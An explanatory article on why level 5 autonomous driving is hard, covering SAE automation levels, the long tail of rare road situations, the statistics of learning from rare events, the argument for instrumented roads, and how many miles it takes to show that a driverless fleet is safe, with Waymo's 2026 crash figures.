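# Why level 5 self-driving is hard: rare road situations and the case for instrumented roads

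## What level 5 means and the argument for instrumented roads

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Engineers, regulators and companies usually describe it on a scale of six levels, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the machine can drive anywhere a competent person could. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the scale. SAE International, a professional association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued the standard in 2014 and revised it in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. Level 4 driverless taxis already carry passengers in many cities, but no system is level 5. One proposal for reaching level 5 is to put part of the equipment into the road instead of the car.

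### The six levels

A system's level depends on who does what while it is switched on, and on whether it works only under limited conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
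| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1. Level 2 adds automatic steering, with the driver still supervising. At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road in some conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but has to take the wheel when the system signals, usually with several seconds' notice. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over while the system is driving.

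SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as grades. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out traffic, pedestrians and most of the weather. A level 3 system for open roads in the rain is much harder to build. The difficulty of reaching a level depends heavily on how simple the surroundings are, and people can change the surroundings as well as the car.

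### Level 4 and level 5 exactly

The *driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, noticing and recognising what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It does not include choosing where to go, when to go or which route to take. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that performs this whole task, so the term applies only at level 3 and above.

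*Fallback* is the response when the driving task cannot continue as normal because a part has failed or the car is leaving the conditions it was designed for. At levels 4 and 5, the system must handle this without human help by reaching a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help. The definition also allows it to stop in its lane.

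The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the makers designed the system to work. It can include particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, as well as requirements for the road, such as clear lane markings or no construction. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Not all limits are technical. For example, a company may leave out a district because it would earn too little there.

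A level 4 system performs both the driving task and the fallback inside its operational design domain. If the domain excludes fog and fog rolls in, a level 4 car that pulls over and waits has done what its level requires.

SAE International defines level 5 as "sustained and unconditional" performance of the driving task and the fallback. FAME's *Level 5* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats that definition as the current consensus. "Unconditional" means that the system must manage all road conditions in its region of the world in which a car "can be reasonably operated by a typically skilled human driver". In a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice, that driver ought to stop, so a level 5 car may also stop and wait for the weather to clear. But a level 5 car in Minnesota must handle the ordinary snow that people there drive through all winter.

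A car that could drive on every road in the United States but may not enter Canada or Mexico, for legal or business reasons, can still be level 5, because the limit does not come from a lack of ability. A car that needs a map can also qualify. One of the standard's examples of level 5 is a car that can drive on all mapped American roads that a human could navigate. SAE International concedes that the literal requirement might be impossible to meet without some allowances like these.

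Manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to what they designed the system to do, and SAE International says no practical set of tests could establish it conclusively. A system designed as level 5 would keep the label even after meeting a road it could not drive. Any future announcement of level 5 would therefore be weak evidence on the engineering question of whether a car can drive wherever a typical person can.

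### How an automated car works, and where surprises get in

Many times a second, an automated car measures its surroundings, works out where it is and what is nearby, predicts how everything will move, chooses a path and follows it. Engineers traditionally build these steps as separate modules. Some developers now train one large neural network to do several of them together, but the steps are the same, and an unusual event can disrupt them in the same ways.

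Cameras detect colour, signs and signals. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Spray, low sun, snow on a lens or a breakdown can make these sensors miss part of the scene.

Many systems then compare the sensor data with a detailed stored map to locate the car precisely and identify the lanes, signs and signals ahead. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, maps a place before it carries passengers there. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the company's preparations, which include mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. But a map can go out of date as soon as a road crew moves its cones. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 car that meets unannounced roadworks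 inside its operational design domain and cannot find a way round.

Perception turns the measurements into objects such as a lorry, a cyclist, a kerb or a lane line. In another of the standard's examples, a car stops because it detects something in its lane that appears too large to drive over, but the object is an empty bag. A system that needs visible lane lines may use its map, its other sensors or the path of the vehicle in front to bridge a short gap where the lines are worn, but then fail on a longer one.

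Prediction software forecasts what each moving thing is likely to do, such as whether a van will pull out or a pedestrian will wait. It learns largely from how road users normally behave, so its forecasts are less reliable when someone drives the wrong way up a ramp or flashes their headlights to invite another car to overtake.

In planning, the car chooses a manoeuvre based on the forecasts and the traffic rules. This can go wrong when the rules change for a few minutes. For example, a police officer might announce over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The car would then be wrong to obey the sign, even though it had read it correctly.

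The last stage is control, which converts the chosen path into steering, power and braking. Control software relies on the car responding as expected, but a car on ice or with a burst tyre does not. Some of these faults are manageable. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 car with a faulty brake that pulls it to the left. The system detects the drift, corrects it and keeps driving until it can stop safely.

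Errors in perception also cause errors in planning. A planner that receives "large solid object" instead of "empty bag" will choose a response that makes sense only for a solid object.

When a car is stuck, its operator may offer *remote assistance*. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras and might tell it that an object in the road is a bag, or suggest a new path around roadworks. The automated driving system still does the driving, so the help does not lower the system's level of automation. Someone who steered and braked from afar would be a remote driver, and remote driving does not count as automation.

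### Where things stand in December 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) put its fleet at 4,000 vehicles on 19 October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, serving 15 American metropolitan areas.

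Waymo reports more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published on 18 November. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites data from the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the two figures are comparable, California accounts for roughly two thirds of Waymo's rides.

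All of this happens inside boundaries that Waymo sets and can expand or shrink. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was adding that area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a single week in late October. In November, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every market after California regulators barred its cars from freeways. People also still help the cars remotely. Hubbard counted 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles.

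Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, is the largest robotaxi operator in China and competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and others, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October and completed about 34 million kilometres of automated driving in the quarter. Those cities include places such as London and Hong Kong, where the company is still testing, so fewer than 30 have a driverless taxi service.

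These services have operating limits, however large they become. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, treats Waymo's cars as level 4 and level 5 as a goal that is still hard to achieve.

### The argument in five premises

Waymo's approach is to enlarge a level 4 domain piece by piece. Whether such growth will ever take in every road and every condition is open to doubt, and the case for instrumented roads begins from that doubt. An *instrumented road* is one with markers, transmitters, sensors or computers that help automated vehicles drive. The argument runs:

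1. Level 5 has no operating limits. The car must handle whatever a typically skilled driver could reasonably handle, and cannot decline a road or a spell of weather because its designers left it out.
2. Rare situations are numerous enough to matter together, even though each one is very unlikely.
3. No developer can teach a car all of these situations, or test it on all of them, in advance.
4. Sensors and transmitters along the road would supply what the car lacks when it meets one.
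5. It is feasible to equip a large network in this way, the US Interstate System being the obvious candidate.

*Conclusion:* the practical way to reach level 5 is to instrument the roads, starting with a large network.

The second premise is that individually rare situations can be common in total. If, to use invented numbers, there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car met each kind once in 100 million miles, it would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would have met over 3,000 odd situations in those three months. Engineers call a distribution of this shape a *long tail*. They call a situation an *edge case* if a system's training or design under-represents it.

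The third premise depends on the word "all", because it claims that something will always be missing from the list, however long the list gets. Developers can still give a car more experience than the road alone provides. Baidu's Apollo World, a simulator released in November 2026, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, which ChinaTechNews equates to about three years of testing with one real car and a safety driver.

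The fourth premise moves from the problem to a remedy. The usual equipment is a *roadside unit*, a fixed radio that exchanges messages with passing vehicles and sometimes has sensors and a computer attached. The general term for such messages is *V2X*, short for "vehicle-to-everything". A unit near a *work zone*, where construction has closed or shifted lanes, could broadcast the new layout before the cones are visible to the car's cameras. A sensor on a pole could detect a stopped lorry beyond a bend, and magnetic markers in the surface could show the lane under snow. The fifth premise is about scale, money and *interchanges*, the junctions where ramps connect a motorway to other roads and where vehicles do much of their merging and crossing.

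Someone could agree that rare situations make level 5 hard and still reject instrumented roads as the remedy. Human drivers, who set the standard for level 5, have not practiced every situation either, and a car that could reason about a new situation as well as they do might not need the road's help. Remote assistance might also get cars through these situations. The case for instrumented roads therefore depends on whether they would deal with rare situations better, or sooner, than these alternatives.

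A car that can drive only on roads with special equipment is level 4 by definition, because an operational design domain can include features that a road must have. SAE International would also call the car "cooperative rather than autonomous", because it depends on outside sources for important functions. Equipping the Interstates could at most free such a car from other limits, such as weather or time of day, while it is on them. Full level 5 would require either equipment on every road that people drive on or a car that can drive without the equipment once it leaves the Interstates.

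## Why rare road situations are so hard to learn

Whether there are too many rare road situations for a car to learn depends partly on what counts as one. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses the engineers' definition of an edge case, which covers any situation that training under-represents, however ordinary it looks to a person. In everyday speech, the term means something freakish, like a sofa in the fast lane. Koopman's examples include heavy parkas in summer, ice-cream trucks in winter, and high-visibility vests if the developers collected their data away from construction sites. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training included neither rain nor roadworks.

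By this test, even night driving can count as long-tail. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a data set of difficult driving scenes, classifies it that way because about 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, an older data set, were recorded during the day.

Rodney Brooks's *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an early essay on the subject, takes many of its examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where parked cars line narrow one-way streets and nobody can get past a stopped vehicle. Brooks takes the first side street when he is behind a rubbish truck, because the truck will stop again every few yards, but he stays behind a delivery van, because the van will probably go some way before its next stop. Residents make this distinction without much thought, but a self-driving car has to be taught it.

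Koopman goes further and defines any mistake by an automated car, equipment faults aside, as an edge case. This stops companies from excusing failures as bad luck. But it also makes the claim that edge cases cause the remaining failures true by definition, so the claim can't be evidence that the world is full of surprises. Koopman also notes that extra training sometimes fails to fix a known problem, as with Waymo's cars and school buses, so some failures may come from how a system learns rather than from a lack of examples.

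### Gaps, outliers, rare events and new combinations

Koopman pictures training data as clusters of points on a chart, for example one cluster for dry roads and another for wet ones. A road that is still damp after rain falls between them. A car trained without examples of damp roads may treat the surface as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response is somewhere in between. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the data gives the car no basis for responding. Once someone notices either kind of gap, developers at least know what data to collect.

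Rare but legitimate events are harder to capture in data. Developers miss them even when they collect data in the right conditions, because they don't collect enough. For example, a dry road is occasionally slippery because somebody has spilled oil or sand on it. Koopman compares this with working out the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a sample of a million tickets. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the sample has only about one chance in 290 of containing a winner, and an analyst could reasonably conclude from it that no grand prize exists.

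Other edge cases combine familiar things in a new way. Koopman's example uses a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any decent training set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. If the pole is loose and the person holding it is a road worker, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow".

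The two scenes can look almost the same in a single camera frame. A car could look for a high-visibility vest, but a pedestrian might be wearing one too. It could look for a work zone, but that may be round the corner. The type of pole and where its base rests also help. An up-to-date detailed map, if the car has one, might show whether a permanent sign stands there.

School traffic adds more variants. A crossing guard's paddle means stop only when it is held out, not when it hangs at the guard's side. A stop sign folded back against a school bus doesn't count either. Koopman also asks whether the car will recognise a pupil with a stop sign printed on a backpack as a pedestrian or as a stop sign.

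A car's subsystems can interact in a huge number of ways. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a failure, and puts the number of possible trouble spots at 100^6, or a trillion. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. Counting each set of six once gives about 1.2 billion, still far more than anyone could fix one at a time.

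A reader of the post raised a better objection, that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". Even a billion combinations would cause few failures if cars almost never met any of them. The difficulty depends on how often a car meets any of these combinations and how many different kinds make up that total.

### Two worlds with the same number of surprises

Invented figures can illustrate the effect of the number of kinds of surprise. World A has 1,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once per million miles on average. World B has 1,000,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once per billion miles on average. In both worlds the car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles on average, so a passenger on an early trip could not tell which world they were in.

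Suppose the developers fix each kind perfectly the first time a car meets it. If cars meet a kind at random, an average of *x* times over the whole distance driven, the chance that they have met it at least once is 1 − e^(−*x*). After 100 million miles, *x* is 100 in World A, and the cars have met practically every kind. In World B, *x* is only 0.1, and the chance is about 0.095. After 100,000 encounters, the cars still haven't met more than 900,000 of the kinds.

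| Miles driven | World A: kinds met | World A: miles per new surprise | World B: kinds met | World B: miles per new surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 2,700 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 22 million | 1% | 1,010 |
| 100 million | practically all | practically never | 9.5% | 1,105 |
| 1 billion | practically all | practically never | 63% | 2,700 |

In World B, then, 100 million miles of perfect repairs stretch the gap between new surprises from 1,000 miles to 1,105.

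Koopman (2018) made the same comparison in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, his slides for a NASA workshop, using dangerous surprises that together occur once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds, a billion miles of testing will show each one about ten times, and the engineers may fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same testing will show only 1% of them, and fixing those will increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. He calls this limit the *heavy-tail ceiling*. A company that tests cars on the road and fixes each failure will improve quickly while it is fixing common problems, then hardly at all. In the abstract for *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concluded that this method alone could never make cars acceptably safe, and that a car would also need a way to detect that it was facing a surprise.

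"Heavy tail" has a stricter meaning in statistics. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch, 2024) uses the term for a distribution in which the probabilities of rare events are "not exponentially bounded". In a thin tail, rarer events become negligible so fast that an engineer can ignore everything past some point, but a heavy tail has no such point. Neither of the invented worlds is heavy-tailed by this standard, because each has a finite list of equally common kinds, and World B only imitates the practical effect.

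Hutter (2021) gives the more general mathematics in *Learning Curve Theory*, though he was not writing about cars. He models a learner that only memorises, answering correctly if it has met an item before and failing otherwise. If item *i* comes up with probability θ_i, the chance of failure after *n* examples is the sum over all items of θ_i(1 − θ_i)^*n*. Each term is the chance that the item comes next multiplied by the chance that the learner has not yet met it.

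If there are *m* equally common items, the failure rate falls roughly as e^(−*n/m*). This happens in both invented worlds, but a thousand times more slowly in World B. In many real collections, the items are not equally common. Word frequencies, for example, roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the *i*th most common item is proportional to *i*^−(α+1) for some positive α. The failure rate then falls only as *n*^−β, where β = α/(1 + α). With α = 1, cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times as much experience. With α = 0.1, halving them takes about 2,000 times as much. Hutter also shows that most of the remaining failures come from items with a probability near 1/*n*. For a fleet that has driven 100 million miles, those would be situations that occur about once in 100 million miles.

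A bigger fleet has very different effects in the two worlds. At the pace of Waymo's driving in California, its cars would run out of new surprises in World A in about four weeks. In World B they would meet about 33,000 surprises a quarter, and the fleet Waymo plans, which is five times larger, would meet about 167,000, most of them new. The risk per trip would be no higher, but the company's engineers and the public would see five times as many odd incidents, which could make the cars seem to be getting worse.

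Expanding to new cities also adds new kinds of rare situations, because cities have their own driving customs. Koopman mentions the "Pittsburgh left", where the first driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light changes. New kinds of situations also appear over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many of the standard data sets were assembled, so a perception system would probably label the rider a pedestrian.

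### The curse of rarity

In both invented worlds, one encounter with a situation is enough to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* why one is usually not enough. Describing a driving scene takes many variables, including the weather, the light, the road layout, and the position and intentions of everyone nearby. With so many variables, even a huge data set covers the possible scenes thinly. Dangerous moments are a tiny part of those possible scenes, so most of the data contain almost no information about them.

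The difficulty arises in the basic step of training, in which a neural network learns from a batch of examples. For each example, the training software calculates which way to adjust the network's parameters to improve the result. It then averages these adjustments and applies the average, called the gradient estimate. Liu and Feng assume that only safety-critical examples carry useful information about safety. The adjustments from ordinary driving then cancel out in the long run, but in any one batch they still shift the parameters at random.

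Suppose that one example in a million is critical and each batch holds 1,000 examples. Then 999 of every 1,000 batches contain no critical example, and for safety purposes the network is learning from noise. Liu and Feng measure this noise as the variance of the gradient estimate. They prove that if a share ρ of the examples is critical, an estimate that uses all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that uses only the gradients from critical examples. In this case, the variance is at least a million times higher.

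Liu and Feng's 2022 draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. It defines rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/ρ, where ρ is the event's frequency, so the variance grows only in proportion to 1/ρ, and an event ten times less frequent means a variance ten times larger. The useful signal shrinks at the same time, and the draft points out that the signal-to-noise ratio falls as well. It follows from the draft's formulas that, for a given relative accuracy, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ρ² if training uses all the examples and as 1/ρ if it uses only the critical ones. Training on only the critical examples therefore requires far fewer of them, but someone still has to find them.

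The factor of 1/ρ depends on the assumption that the size of a nudge is unrelated to whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. The assumption looks weaker later on, because a network that already handles ordinary driving well should get only small nudges from more of it, and so less noise. The theorem is better read as a description of where the difficulty comes from than as a forecast of how much data a mature system needs.

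Choosing the critical examples is hard too. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. And a recording that ends in a crash may be uneventful for most of its length, until another driver does something dangerous.

In perception data, common objects can outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. A run of misread camera frames can cause harm where a single one might not, and such runs are even rarer in the data.

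Prediction software has to estimate the probability of unlikely behaviour, such as a pedestrian stepping out in the middle of a block. If the true probability is one in a million and the model estimates zero, its average score hardly changes, but the car doesn't brake. If the estimate is too high, the car brakes for people who are only standing on the kerb.

A planning system that learns by imitating human drivers has few dangerous moments to imitate, and one that learns by trial and error seldom receives the rewards or penalties that would teach it to handle them. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a planner is safe, but such proofs rely on assumptions about how other road users behave, and those assumptions are hard to check against events that almost never happen. All of this gets harder as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

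Liu and Feng think "long tail" is the wrong name for the problem because the shape of the distribution is "not essential" and rarity alone leaves too little data to learn from. They have a point, since an event that happened once in a billion miles would be hard to learn from ordinary driving even if it were the only thing that ever went wrong. But if engineers know what the event is, they can stage it on a test track or simulate it 10,000 times. They can't do that for events nobody has thought of, a limitation of both test tracks and simulators that Koopman's slides also describe. Rarity is therefore expensive but manageable when there are only a few kinds of event, and becomes a serious obstacle when there are many and most are unknown.

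Liu and Feng suggest roadside sensors as one way to make dangerous moments less frequent. But they warn that the extra data add delay and complexity, and that many existing methods may worsen a car's perception and decisions in the situations that matter.

### Memorising and reasoning

Human drivers haven't practiced for every rare situation either. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours. In 2026, Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told the technology news outlet Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case is like playing Pokémon and "doesn't work very well" because new ones keep turning up. He argued that a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons copes better because teenagers can reason about situations they have never seen.

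The comparison somewhat overstates what the 100 hours teach, because a new driver has also spent 16 years learning that balls roll, dogs pull and people look where they are about to walk. But the argument still holds, because very little of that was driving practice, and knowledge gained elsewhere can substitute for practice.

Koopman gives an example of this from his own driving. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He might have driven between them, but something felt wrong, so he slowed down. When he looked again, he saw that the dog was standing on its hind legs and realised that it was straining against a leash he could not see. He had no stored example of a dog on an invisible leash, but he noticed that something was odd, gave himself time by slowing down, and used what he knew about dogs.

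In the invented worlds, reasoning reduces the number of situations a car must learn separately. Suppose that the million kinds in World B fall into 1,000 families of 1,000 kinds each, and that meeting any member of a family teaches the car how to handle the rest. Each kind comes up once per billion miles, so each family comes up once per million. World B is then equivalent to World A, and the cars would meet practically every family within 10 million miles. Hutter's learner gets stuck only because it cannot apply what it learns about one item to another. Some responses apply even more broadly. Another reader of the LessWrong post observed that people have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work whether or not the driver can name the thing. For example, a car that slows down for any solid object in its lane doesn't need to learn about sofas separately.

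But the families have to be the right ones. The two scenes with the stop sign look alike but require different behaviour, so a system that copies its response from the nearest familiar example will get one of them wrong. Brooks's rubbish truck and delivery van present the same problem. Knowing that the van is like the truck is no help to a driver who doesn't know why each has stopped. New combinations of familiar things are therefore a harder test of reasoning than strange objects.

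The car also has to notice when it is in trouble. Koopman slowed down before he understood what he was looking at. He writes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar input, and that getting a car to recognise when it needs help is far from solved. Whether current models reason well enough is a separate question, and *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (March 2026) gives one answer in its title. Meanwhile, companies use remote assistance to supply much of the missing common sense.

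It is therefore probably true that no developer can teach a car every rare situation in advance. That rules out a car that has to memorise them, but it is less of a problem for one that can generalise. How much of a problem depends on how many situations still need their own response, and nobody has a good estimate of that number. Koopman agrees that catching every edge case was never the standard. The residual risk has to be low enough for people to accept, and he thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

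### How firm is the evidence for a heavy tail?

Koopman has always qualified this claim. On the 2018 slide that introduces the idea, he wrote "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In the later essay, he expects a heavy tail but says only that it "might be" too heavy to train for. There is less direct evidence for a heavy tail than the phrase's popularity suggests.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a measurement. The team used a neural network to predict the next acceleration of human-driven and automated vehicles recorded in the United States, Europe and China, along with a standard deviation for how far off each prediction might be. They then counted how often the real acceleration missed the prediction by more than a given number of standard deviations. Under the bell curve that most earlier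 models used, misses of more than five standard deviations should almost never happen, but on average they happened about 70,000 times as often as the curve predicts. A power law fitted the misses far better, and when the team built it into a traffic simulator, the simulated crash rates were close to real ones.

The figure of 70,000 needs some caution. The fitted curve for Waymo's cars implies that about 3% of their accelerations were more than five predicted standard deviations from the expected value. The curve for another data set, MicroSimACC, implies about 20%. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values that far from the mean if the standard deviation is correct, so the network's predictions were badly off for at least one data set. Part of the fat tail may therefore come from predicted standard deviations that were too small. The bell curve still looks like a poor model of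 driving. But Chen and colleagues measured how large the deviations are, and the argument about learning depends on how many kinds there are, since ten thousand cases of harsh braking could all have the same cause.

Waymo's engineers have measured rarity more directly. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult situations, using software that combined fixed rules with a multimodal language model. The software flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The chief executive of Motional, another robotaxi company, said at a trade show in January 2026 that under 1% of its fleet's data was useful, according to Tech Brew. These figures support Liu and Feng by showing that interesting driving is scarce, but they don't distinguish World A from World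 B, since surprises are equally scarce in both. Xu and colleagues sorted their scenes into only 11 broad categories, including "Spotlight", for scenes picked by hand, and "Others".

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, found that prediction error falls as a power law with the amount of computing used in training, on data dominated by routine manoeuvres such as driving straight. This is an indirect clue that road situations may have a heavy tail, because Hutter's memorising learner also produces a power law when items follow a Zipf distribution. But the result fits other explanations too. Even in Hutter's simple model, most distributions with an endless list of items give some kind of power law, and Waymo's models do much more than memorise.

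California's disengagement reports, which record when a test car left automated mode, are weak evidence to the contrary. In World B, with a fleet that could only memorise, the disengagement rate would hardly fall for the first 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites an analysis in which disengagements per mile fell as companies drove further, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes modelling that found improvement at some manufacturers but not all. So either the tail is lighter than in World B or the cars were generalising from what they met, but we can't tell which from the reports. Disengagement rates are also a poor guide to safety, because a disengagement is not a crash and a cautious test driver may take over when nothing is wrong.

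A better test would use a method from ecology. Hutter notes that his formula for the learner's failures matches one that researchers use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. A fleet's engineers could sort every surprise by kind and count the kinds that had turned up exactly once. After 100 million miles, about 90,000 of the 100,000 surprises in World B would be of kinds seen only once, compared with none in World A.

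How complete a set of test drives looks depends on how finely engineers divide road situations into a list of types. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) drew more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from highD, a set of recordings from German motorways, and found that under certain conditions these scenarios could cover the whole list. It left open whether the recordings were complete. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) tried several levels of detail on the same 113,767 segments of simulated driving. One coarse scheme had covered all but one of its classes after about 59,000 segments, while the full scheme had covered 26% by the end, with 3,702 classes still unseen.

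## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A company that can't list every rare situation can still count crashes. If its cars crash rarely enough over a long enough distance, the total risk must be low, whatever situations they met. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a short clean record may be luck. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long the record would have to be. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had logged about 1.3 million miles of automated driving.

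### The calculation from 2016

Kalra and Paddock took the American death rate for 2013 as their benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles). Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as deadly. The chance of a death in any one mile, *p*, is then 1.09 × 10^−8, and the chance of driving a mile without one is 1 − *p*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for such a small *p* is practically e^(−*pn*). For 100 million miles this is 34%, so about a third of such fleets would have had no deaths by then.

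Statisticians usually want the chance of such luck to be no more than 5%, and call the result "95% confidence". Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two would need about 578 million.

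Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below some limit. If a fleet can expect *x* deaths over a given distance, the actual number will be within about 1.96√*x* of *x* 95% of the time. The count could easily be off by 4, or 100%, when 4 deaths are expected, but only by about 20, or 20%, when 100 are. Kalra and Paddock asked for a precision of 20%, so 1.96√*x* has to be a fifth of *x*, and *x* is (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles.

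They also calculated that the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. Showing a 5% difference would take 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing a difference in those rates would take far fewer miles.

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
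|---|---|---|---|
| To show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive the shortest of the distances for deaths and about 500 years to drive the longest. They concluded that no developer could prove its cars safe by test driving before releasing them. No developer did, and Waymo put its cars into service without that proof. It collected most of its miles while carrying passengers, which is close to the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars were covering the imagined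 fleet's yearly distance about every six weeks.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of about 1,023, or 82% fewer. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit while driving, whoever was at fault.

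The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and leaves freeways out of its own figures too. It counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them, and counting it once would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

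Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. Driving in the busiest part of a city is more dangerous than average for that city, so Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by the miles its cars drive there. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The last step corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be about 74%. The serious-injury figures do not include this correction.

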